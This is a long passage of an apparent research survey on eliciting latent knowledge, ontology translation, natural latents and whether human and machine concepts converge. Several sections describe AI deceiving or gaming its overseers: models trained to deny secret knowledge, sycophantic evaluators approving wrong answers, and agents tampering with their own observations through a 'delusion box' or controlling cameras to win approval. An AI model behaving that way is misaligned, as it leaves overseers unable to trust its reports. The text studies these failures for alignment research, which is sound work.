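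A method that looks for consistency might find what people would believe instead of the truth, because that is also a consistent pattern. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave language models pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one solution at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added punctuation to a random solution, most methods lost less than 5 points, and when they changed its tense, most lost less than 2.

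They also asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In a third test, the methods had to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing mostly or only safe examples. A probe trained on easy questions with known answers gave the best result. This approach is close to the strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

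No method did well reliably. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, which are much weaker than current ones, and left out methods that retrain the whole model, so better results may be possible. Their warning about silent failure applies more widely, because people who don't know the right answers won't notice that a method has found political leaning instead of truth.

A model might also deny what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques for eliciting the secrets involved writing the beginning of a model's reply and letting the model continue. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had trained the secrets into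 the models and could state them in ordinary words.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose telling a model how good its evaluator is. They trained a model to judge answers to one-digit additions, and rewarded it partly for agreeing with users who were wrong. Each prompt carried a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, they used a label of 0%, lower than any in training. The model approved wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement.

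In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The model had scored 82.0% before training on any slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. The scores came from a language model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles.

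In the vault example, the equivalent would be asking the reporter what an evaluator who could see everything would say. Even a human simulator would have to use the predictor's information about the theft to answer correctly. But every evaluator in its training would have had limited sight, so it might instead simulate a person with a slightly better camera. One-digit additions can't show which it would do.

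### Acceptable as seen, acceptable if informed

Bounded alignment depends on whether people find an agent's conduct acceptable. When people don't perceive everything the agent perceives, "acceptable" can mean two things. An action is "acceptable as seen" if people accept it based on what they observed, and "acceptable if informed" if they would accept it after learning the relevant facts.

An agent can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and people object to 100 of them, including 60 harmless ones that they misunderstood. They accept another 2,000 that they would reject if they knew what had happened. The share of unacceptable actions is 0.01% when judged by what people perceive, but 0.204% when judged by what they would reject if informed, which includes the 2,000 actions and the 40 sound objections. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the agent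 passes the first standard and fails the second.

Acceptability as seen is easy to measure but is a poor definition of alignment. An agent that controlled every camera could satisfy it perfectly no matter what it did, and Lang and colleagues' theorem shows how training for approval can push an agent in that direction. Acceptability as seen can still serve as a proxy where people see most of what matters. Acceptability if informed is much closer to what people want from the agent, but it is harder to state precisely.

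One difficulty is deciding which facts are relevant. The controller could display all 200 numbers every second, but that would not improve its owners' understanding. Somebody has to select the facts, based on what the owners value. This creates another form of teaching risk, because a controller with no indication that residue matters has no basis for reporting it. The wording also matters, as it did with the survival and mortality rates of a medical treatment.

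A more precise version could count a verdict as informed only if no further true information would reverse it. An owner might object when she hears that the controller adds a chemical to the water, accept it when she learns that the chemical is a disinfectant, and object again when she learns that it leaves a residue. Her last verdict counts as informed if nothing else she could learn would change it. Two owners might settle on different verdicts, but bounded alignment already allows for some disagreement.

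### Facts without human concepts

People cannot see the theft of the diamond, but anyone can understand it. Christiano and colleagues deliberately use questions like whether the diamond was stolen, which raise no deep philosophical problems. In a talk summary that Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that a method limited to easy cases, in which the model clearly knows something and people have an obvious way to put it into words, would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

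The informed standard can also apply to some facts that people have no concepts for. In 1850 nobody had the concept of ionising radiation, but anyone could have understood that carrying a certain rock in their pocket would make them ill. Similarly, the controller could warn its owners, without explaining the cause, that a crop will make people ill. The owners can give an informed verdict if they understand the consequences they care about.

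The standard becomes unclear when people can understand neither a fact nor any consequence of it that matters to them. Suppose one of the controller's numbers measures a property that has no human name and makes no difference to taste, health or anything else the owners can describe. The owners might still care about the property if they understood it. Hardly anyone before the late eighteenth century had the concept of a species going extinct, and many people now care about extinctions that will never affect them.

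Extinction was easy to explain because people already understood death and kinds of animal. If the controller's property can be explained just as easily with concepts the owners already have, we can ask what they would think once they understood it. Otherwise they would have to learn a new concept, and different ways of teaching it might lead them to different judgments. There would then be no single answer to what they would accept if informed. The owners could tell the controller to avoid plans whose effects it can't describe to them. This would rule out some good plans, and it would work only if the controller reported honestly when it couldn't describe an effect.

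### Testing informed verdicts

Researchers could test how much this problem matters by using facts that experts understand and most people don't. Suppose a controller changes the chemistry of a crop in several ways. One group would give a verdict after seeing only the harvest, a second after also hearing the consequences in everyday language, and a third after learning the chemistry. If the second and third groups agreed, people could give informed verdicts without learning the agent's concepts. If they disagreed, anyone using the informed standard would have to specify how much people must learn, and how.

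Researchers could use the same crops to test a reporter, training it only on questions that untrained people could answer correctly and then asking it questions that only a chemist could answer. Answers that matched the chemists' would be evidence of direct translation, while answers that repeated untrained people's mistakes would suggest a human simulator. The chemists are human too, so neither experiment could include a fact that no human can understand. But researchers could repeat both with increasingly difficult concepts and see whether the verdicts became less reliable or the reporter less honest.

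## Carrying goals and concepts from one world model to another

To answer honestly, the reporter in the vault would have to translate the predictor's variables into human terms such as "diamond". Goals need a translation in the other direction. When people state a goal in their own terms, the agent has to connect it with something in its own world model. That connection can also break later, in an ontological crisis, when the agent adopts a better world model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looks for a way to repair it. ("Ontology" is his word for a world model.)

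### Diamonds without carbon atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia, illustrates the problem with an agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so any failure must have another cause.

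Suppose the agent's designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's world model, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the agent discovers quantum physics and adopts a model made of fields. This model contains no type-6 objects, so the count is zero in every future the agent considers, and the goal no longer favours any plan over another.

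A chemist would say that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep counting diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known general formula for it.

Designers could instead restrict the agent to atomic models. It would then have to explain the results of quantum experiments in terms of classical atoms alone. Arbital argues that the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, because only that universe contains the kind of carbon it cares about, and it's hard to guess what it would do in ours.

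According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise long before an agent discovers new physics, when it merely finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. Suppose the greenhouse controller retrains overnight and its 200 numbers become 300. An engineer's instruction to keep the 12th number low would now apply to whatever the new 12th number tracks.

A reader commenting below the article objects that the diamond example creates the difficulty by encouraging designers to write the goal directly into one model of physics. The reader suggests letting the agent learn what "diamond" means from its perceptions, so that the same learning process would update the meaning when its model of physics changed. The reader accepts that getting agents to care about the real world is a problem, but finds the diamond example a strange way to describe it. The objection is a good one against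 counting type-6 objects, but an agent that learns from perceptions may learn the wrong thing, as the human simulator does. When its model of physics changed, such an agent might carry over the goal of making things that look like diamonds.

### Goals about observations

An agent's input channels stay the same when its world model changes, so designers could avoid ontological crises by defining the goal over observations. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, works this way. It considers every computable explanation of its inputs and maximises a numerical reward that is one of those inputs, so its goal stays defined even if it adopts a new theory of physics.

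An agent whose goal is defined by its sensor input could achieve that goal by tampering with the input. For example, an agent that wanted its webcam to show diamonds could put a picture in front of the lens. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses a more general version of this problem, the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau, which lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose the agent gets an average reward of 0.9 without using the box and the maximum reward, 1, by using it. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, using it is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most 0.9P + (1 − P), assuming the agent gets the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box is then certain to be better once P exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the agent can explore until it is that confident.

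De Blanc rejects goals about rewards because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers want in the world.

Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and wants them to be happy there, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them. In his two simple examples, calculating utility from the model removes the agent's incentive for self-delusion. Designers can't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they would supply specifications, such as descriptions and pictures of the things that matter, for the agent to match to parts of its model. But the specifications may match nothing in the model, so the agent still needs a way to translate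 them into the model's terms.

### From four squares to five

De Blanc's method produces such a translation automatically for small models. Each model has a finite set of hidden states. At every step, the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and the resulting state produces an observation. The matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and the matrix A contains the probabilities of each observation in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

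The translation is a stochastic map φ, which assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. If U gives the utility of every old state, a new state s has the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) × U(t)

The map goes from the new model to the old one, although the goal is carried from old to new, because the agent now thinks in new states and has to look up their value in the old model.

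To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. (It need not be a true inverse.) He then looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other:

- T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ, for every action x
- T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹, for every action x
- A₁ ≈ A₀ φ
- A₀ ≈ A₁ φ⁻¹

The matrices in each product apply from right to left. In the first, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of the action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The last two conditions require translated states to produce the same observations as the originals. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in these two terms, but de Blanc's text describes them as they appear here.) He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how poorly one probability distribution approximates another,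 and minimises the total.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs produced the map below. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

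| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end carries over well because the agent can see when it is there. The match is poor in the middle, where the extra square has to fit and all the squares look alike. Moving right from the third square in the new model always takes the agent to the fourth. Making the same prediction through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

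With the other goal, the agent would walk to the new fourth square and treat the third as about half as good, because the new third square resembles two old squares equally and only one of them had any value. The half doesn't represent uncertainty about where the agent is. Whether the fourth square is the right destination depends on why somebody chose the old third square. The agent should go to the fourth if the old square was chosen for being next to the window at the right end, but to the third if it was chosen for being two steps from the door at the left end. The method gives the same answer in both cases, because de Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models.

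Arbital gives a chemical example of the same gap. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons leaves unclear whether carbon-14 counts. A more serious example involves chimpanzees. If people redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, they also implicitly decide how much chimpanzees matter. So even with a very good translation method, somebody would still have to make some value judgements.

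De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and intractable for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, which constrain the translation. Suppose the new model's sensors reported only "end" or "not end", and its actions were two unlabelled buttons. A map that reversed the corridor would then fit as well as the correct one, and could send the agent to the wrong end. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a similar case in which a translation between "Latin" and "English" concepts is consistent throughout but swaps "one" and "zero". Selecting the right translation requires something outside the two models. The greenhouse controller and its owners share neither sensors nor actions, so de Blanc's method would have no basis for translating between their models.

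### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model, rather than how to find the best available map. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probability of every combination of values for two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those values with completely different latent variables.

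A latent variable *mediates* between the observables X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value, so that once the latent is known, neither observable helps to predict the other. A latent is *redundant* if its value can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. Measuring either of two well-separated parts of the gas is enough to find it. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one part give almost no information about those in the other.

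The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. For latents with finitely many values, the proof that naturalness is enough takes five steps:

1. Alice's latent is redundant, so she can calculate it from X₁ with some rule f₁ and from X₂ with some rule f₂. The two results always agree.
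2. Bob gives the same probabilities to the observables, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree in his model too.
3. Take any value of Bob's latent. His latent mediates, so given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and therefore f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are as well.
4. Let p be the probability, given that value, that f₁(X₁) equals some result v. Since the two results always agree, p is also the probability that both equal v. But they are independent, so this probability is also p × p. The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1, so v is either impossible or certain.
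5. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly one value of Alice's, which means that hers is a function of his.

No weaker condition would be enough. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, learning X₂ can't tell him anything more about it. He could equally use X₂. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, her latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

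The theorem must assume that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, it would also cover a latent that always equals 7, which explains nothing but is trivially a function of anything Bob might use.

### A shared bit and a hidden coin

Suppose two laboratories test the same crop for contamination. Each report contains a verdict, which is always correct, and a random serial number. Alice's latent is whether the crop is contaminated. It is natural because she can read it from either report and the reports have nothing else in common. Bob might use the whole first report as his latent, including the serial number. Alice's concept can be translated into Bob's terms because his latent contains the verdict.

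Now suppose each laboratory is right only 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and half of all crops are contaminated. Alice's latent is again the true condition of the crop, which she knows only through the two reports. It mediates between the reports because the laboratories' mistakes are independent, but it isn't redundant because neither report determines it.

Bob uses the first verdict as his latent and doesn't represent the crop's true condition at all. He expects the second laboratory to agree with the first 82% of the time. Alice expects the same, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. No collection of paired reports could show that either of them has the worse model. Yet Bob's latent doesn't determine Alice's. Before any tests, the crop's condition is uncertain by 1 bit, and after the first verdict the remaining uncertainty is

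−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Bob's latent therefore leaves nearly half of the original uncertainty unresolved. Even someone with both reports would be missing about 0.26 bits. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) analyses a related problem in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements by a few underlying factors. Researchers may know how many factors there are and still be unable to determine their values fully.

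Bob's model leaves out what the owners care about, the crop's true condition, even though his predictions are perfect by Alice's standards.

More evidence can turn the hidden coin into an approximately natural latent. Suppose 18 laboratories test the crop, and Alice treats their reports as two batches of nine. The majority in a batch is wrong less than once in a thousand crops, so either batch leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the crop's condition. In the approximate version of the theorem, Bob's latent leaves uncertainty of at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Any latent that exactly mediates between the two batches would therefore determine the crop's condition to within about 0.02 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way because it usually gives much better guarantees.

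A small average error can still hide a serious one. If only one crop in a thousand is contaminated, the uncertainty about whether a given crop is contaminated is 0.011 bits before anyone tests it. A guarantee that the error is at most 0.02 bits would be useless, because even a latent unrelated to contamination would satisfy it. For rare disasters, the permitted error has to be far smaller than the uncertainty about whether the disaster will happen.

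### What the theorem leaves open

Alice and Bob have to agree about the observables, which is a strong assumption for agents with different senses. The greenhouse owners and the controller need at least two observations in common, but they don't have to share them all. An engineer might give the controller the laboratory's reports and the records of which customers fell ill.

The agents' predictions also have to agree exactly. In the discussion below the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem isn't always robust to approximate agreement. This is a problem because people usually want a powerful agent partly because it predicts better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell say that another version of the theorem, based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, does tolerate small disagreements.

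Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It doesn't provide a way to find one inside a trained network. Wentworth and Lorell see a reason for hope in the way babies learn words. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. If an engineer knew that exactly one of the controller's 200 numbers tracked contamination, eight well-chosen yes-or-no tests could in principle identify it, since eight tests can distinguish up to 2⁸, or 256, candidates. But each test has to distinguish between the remaining candidates. Past harvests didn't distinguish between the 12th, 61st and 90th numbers, and a thousand more harvests like them wouldn't either.

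What people value might not be a natural latent. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* contrasts the difference between tulips and sunflowers with the category of things that were polite in Victorian society. In its simplified data, either the height or the colour of a flower is enough to tell its species, and height and colour are unrelated within a species. So an agent that had never heard of tulips would have good reason to group them together, but much less reason to invent the category of Victorian politeness. Naturalness also depends on the data, since colour would stop identifying tulips if somebody painted them all blue.

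Someone in the discussion of the theorem makes the related point that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. For example, you may care whether the acquaintance who disappeared ten years ago is happy, but you have no observation that would settle it, let alone two.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests using natural latents to address the pointers problem. This is most promising for things that leave many independent traces. Illness shows up in a person's temperature, blood and complaints, so an agent could arrive at something like the concept of illness without copying it from people. An agent seems less likely to recover the concepts of dignity and fairness this way, though nobody has shown that it can't.

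### Weaker tests and more complicated concepts

Researchers have since tried to make naturalness easier to test. The theorem requires each observable to determine the latent. A looser condition requires only that, once one observable is known, the latent reveals nothing more about the other. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) noted that latents meeting the looser condition are relatively easy to find in data, by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. It also claimed to prove that whenever such a latent exists, so does one meeting the strict condition, with only a modestly larger error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through the proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw.

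In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) gives a new proof that if some latent meets the looser conditions with a total error of e, another meets the strict ones with a total error of at most 1,771 × e. He produced the proof with the help of language models and checked it by computer. Contributors to the discussion report lowering the constant to 96. Guaranteeing a strict error below 0.1 bits requires a loose error below about 0.00006 bits with the original constant, or about 0.001 bits with the improved one. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is close to 2, which would make the test far more useful.

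Concepts also come in layers, which a single latent can't capture. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains a more general theory by Sam Eisenstat, in which each latent belongs to a particular set of observables. In its example, points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two pairs. A good model has a latent for the centre of each cluster, another for the centre of each pair, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. The theory penalises any information in a model's latents beyond what the observables contain.

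If two agents both have models with no such waste, their concepts correspond in the following sense. For any set of observables, each agent has a collection of latents that belong to that set or to a larger one containing it, and each agent's collection is a function of the other's. Natural latents are the special case where all the observables share one latent. In the greenhouse, condensation might allow separate translations for the health of a plant, a bench of plants and the whole crop. But a perfect condensation still requires each observation alone in a set to determine the latents above it, so the hidden coin remains a problem. *Research directions in condensation* acknowledges that the theory needs better-developed examples.

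### Which differences matter for a goal

Machine-learning researchers study a similar question, called identifiability, about when a system can recover the latent variables that produced its observations. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that exact recovery is rarely the right target, because renaming or rescaling the latents may leave a model's mechanisms unchanged. It recommends allowing the recovered latents to differ from the originals in ways that preserve the model's meaning.

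A difference between two world models can matter for a goal even when it doesn't affect prediction. *DSReg* (2026) describes a result by Klindt and others for worlds whose latents are normally distributed. Under certain conditions, a network recovers all the latents together but may rotate them. If the true latents are ripeness r and residue c, a rotation of 45 degrees gives (r + c)/√2 and (r − c)/√2. A controller could predict just as well with these two numbers. But if its owners believed the first number measured residue and told the controller to keep that number low, they would also be telling it to grow unripe fruit.

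With further assumptions, such as extra variables or limits on how the latents produce observations, researchers can prove that a system recovers each latent separately, up to order and sign. The sign matters for a goal because, if the number for residue rises when residue falls, an instruction to minimise that number would make the controller behave like the poisoner. Checking the number against one crop with known residue would be enough to correct the sign.

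Other work carries over knowledge about what things do rather than what they are. *RoleWorld* (2026) describes the things in an environment by their functional roles, such as "restores health", which might apply to a cow in one environment and a plant in another. It reuses general rules about each role in a new environment and learns from experience which things fill which roles. In a set of test environments called MARS, agents that transferred knowledge this way earned more reward on average than the alternatives. When the system made wrong predictions, correcting the roles was often enough to make its predictions useful again without changing the rules.

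*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that good behaviour can carry over too. If two tasks share some abstract states and their rewards put the same weights on the same outcomes, the best policy for the abstract task also gives the best actions in the parts of the second task that the shared states cover. This is helpful for a robot that moves to another building. But it assumes that somebody has already expressed the goal in terms both tasks share, and finding those terms is the difficult part for the greenhouse controller.

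A role can also mislead when properties that used to occur together no longer do, as would happen with redness and ripeness if the controller used its lamps to redden unripe fruit.

### Alignment as translation

If goals and concepts need translation, perhaps alignment consists of translating them well. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* comes close to this view, describing alignment as a local map, Φ, from one party's representations to a form the other can process. Designers have to choose what the map preserves, including what each party is trying to estimate and how much each kind of error matters.

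In the greenhouse, it matters how heavily each kind of error is weighted. If contamination is rare, a translation of the controller's 200 numbers into "safe" and "unsafe" could make few errors overall and still miss most contaminated crops. The owners would probably accept many false alarms to avoid one missed poisoning, so the best translation for them might be less accurate on average than one designed to match the controller's information as closely as possible.

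Translating goals and concepts well between world models isn't sufficient for alignment, because a gardener and a poisoner can understand each other perfectly and want opposite things. It isn't always necessary either, since people house-train dogs without translating much. Translation does give people a way to apply a preference-based definition of alignment to an agent whose model has no obvious place for what people want. If the agent already has its own goals, people would also need to translate in the other direction to find out what those goals are.

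Human experience is some evidence that goals can survive a change of model. People who learn that their children consist of atoms don't usually stop loving them. Arbital suggests that some of the anguish people feel about a universe of "mere atoms" is an ontology identification problem, because their desires attach to people and colours but don't automatically attach to descriptions of atoms. Most seem to get over it, and de Blanc recommends finding out how. But people keep their old concepts alongside the new physics, and their bodies and families give them constant reasons to use those concepts. An agent that replaced its model entirely might lack both the old concepts and the reasons to use them.

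### Finding out whether goals carry over

Researchers could test translation by training two agents with different sensors in the same simulated greenhouse, giving them only a few shared records. They would define a goal in one agent's model and use one of these methods to translate it into the other's. They would then add something like the disinfectant valve, so that measures of safety that had always agreed gave different results. Finally, they would check whether the second agent still grew safe fruit, weighting rare but serious failures by the harm they did.

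They could repeat this with fewer shared records and a second agent that predicted much better than the first. If the translated goal still worked, the theorem's requirement of exact agreement would look like a limitation of the mathematics. If it failed as soon as the second agent became the better predictor, people would have little reason to rely on this kind of translation for very capable agents. A proof that required only approximate agreement would also help, especially if its error bounds were tight enough to be informative about rare events.

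How well a concept translates probably also depends on the kind of concept. Temperature should translate easily, illness less easily, and fairness perhaps not at all. Testing many such concepts would show how much of what people value the theorem covers. Experiments on how similar human and machine representations already are would also be relevant to this question.

Some disagreements would remain even then. Researchers could show people cases that only the new model can describe, such as the extra square in the corridor, and ask how their old goal applies. If nearly everyone gave the same answer, it would be fair to call a translation right or wrong. If people still disagreed after learning all the relevant facts, the old goal wouldn't determine the answer, and somebody would have to decide what to want.

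## How far human and machine representations resemble each other in experiments

An agent that arrived at human concepts on its own would not need a translation map. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has developed, predicts that capable agents will do this for many everyday concepts, because the structure of the world leads very different learners to summarize it in the same way. The opposite prediction is that a powerful agent's concepts may be as different from ours as quantum fields are from tables and chairs.

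### Why concepts might or might not converge

The natural latents theorem gives one reason to expect convergence, at least for things like temperature that many separate observations reveal. Limited computing power also gives an agent good reason to use concepts like that of a cannonball, because calculating the ball's path from quantum mechanics would take vastly more computation than treating it as a single heavy object. Agents that learn a human language may also have to learn the concepts its words express.

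*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect an AI's concepts to differ from ours. The world may allow many equally good ways of sorting things, and ours may reflect human needs and human brains. Better concepts than ours may exist for a given task, and training on that task would then favour them. And if the true structure of the world is very unlike our everyday picture, an agent's concepts may move further from ours as its model of the world improves. The essay also weakens the argument that advanced concepts demand too many resources, because such concepts sometimes make a hard problem easy, and a more capable agent can better handle demanding ones.

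A thought experiment takes the second prediction to its extreme. Suppose the greenhouse controller had unlimited computing power and predicted everything by simulating quantum fields. It could predict what the laboratory would report about any tomato, but it might still not use the concept of contamination. If its training had rewarded it for matching the laboratory's reports, it could have learned to track either the poison in the fruit or the ink on the laboratory's paper. Neither is a basic object in a world of quantum fields, and both give the right answer while the laboratory is open. If the laboratory closed, a controller that tracked ink would be pursuing something unrelated to food.

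Critics of this argument reply that it describes an ordinary failure to generalise, which more varied training might prevent, and that the laboratory could stay open. Nobody could run such a simulation, and those who use the example mean it as a worst case. Real agents have limited resources, so much of the dispute is about which shortcuts they learn, and experiments can investigate that.

Some experiments could establish much more than others. Showing that two systems arrange the same objects similarly does not identify a shared concept. Researchers can identify a concept by reading it out of a machine, but the machine may not use it. Teaching people a machine's concept can show that humans can grasp it, and changing the concept inside the machine can show that it affects the machine's behaviour.

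### Do models arrange things alike?

In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. The evidence was that models' similarity scores rose with their capability.

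One such score measures how many neighbours two models share. A researcher shows both models the same 1,000 pictures and, for each picture, lists the ten others that each model represents most similarly to it. The score is the average percentage of pictures that the two models' lists have in common. Two unrelated models would score about 1%, because each list contains ten of the 999 other pictures.

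*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but accepts that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. Critics of the convergence claim have questioned the scores used to measure it.

Some measures show similarity between almost any two sets of representations. Suppose two models each represent the same 100 tomatoes, using 200 numbers per tomato. Some linear function will almost always turn one model's numbers exactly into the other's, even if all the numbers are random, because the function has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit 100 tomatoes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that a permissive enough standard can make convergence nearly trivial on a small sample, while differently built models generally can't meet a standard that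 requires identical distances. So the convergence hypothesis is neither definitely true nor definitely false until somebody specifies what they are comparing, on which inputs and by which standard.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a model deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing of objects between two models and recalculates the score. Any similarity that remains after shuffling can't come from the models representing the same objects in similar ways. After the correction, the apparent convergence in how models arrange objects overall largely disappeared. Models still matched well in which objects were neighbours, even across different types of input, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore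 propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

Shared neighbourhoods are still useful, even when larger distances differ. Suppose there are six tomatoes, two ripe, two green and two contaminated. For both the owners and the controller, each tomato's nearest neighbour is the other one of its kind. But the owners place the contaminated pair far from the rest, while the controller places it beside the ripe pair. The instruction "avoid the contaminated kind" could carry over to the controller, because it also groups the contaminated tomatoes together. The instruction "avoid anything very unlike a good tomato" would fail, because the controller represents contaminated tomatoes as similar to ripe ones.

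The correction is disputed. A model has many layers, or stages of processing, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best score. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons, while two with 48 offer 2,304, so bigger models have more chances to match by luck. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating this best score can produce the disappearance that Gröger and colleagues reported. They also argue that agreement about neighbours is among the weakest kinds of agreement, while the original hypothesis is about the strongest, so the evidence was never strong enough to support it. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right.

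Training doesn't necessarily make models more alike either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole arrangements, models with random parameters scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and shared statistics of language. The two scores don't establish this explanation, because training could have removed similarity due to design and added a smaller amount due to learning. CKA is also one of the measures whose upward trend largely disappeared under Gröger and colleagues' correction. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high raw score as evidence of shared learning.

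The same paper found that similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. So models may represent a question in similar ways even if they then process it differently.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection based on the disjunction problem. If an internal state is active for horses and also for cows on a dark night, something has to make it represent "horse" instead of "horse or cow in the dark", and a similarity score can't settle which it represents. The paper recommends looking at how a representation functions in a task.

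Most of these results also compare models with one another, and two models could converge on something no person has ever thought of. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that, if brains share the representation that models are approaching, models should match brain recordings better when they are larger, have learned a broader set of tasks, or handle several types of input. Anyone testing the prediction about larger models would have to correct for size, since a larger model can score higher without being more like a brain.

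### Human chess concepts in a self-taught machine

Finding a human concept in a machine's internal activity is more specific evidence of resemblance than a similarity score. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing like a person. Yet probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its internal activity. Many of these became recoverable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

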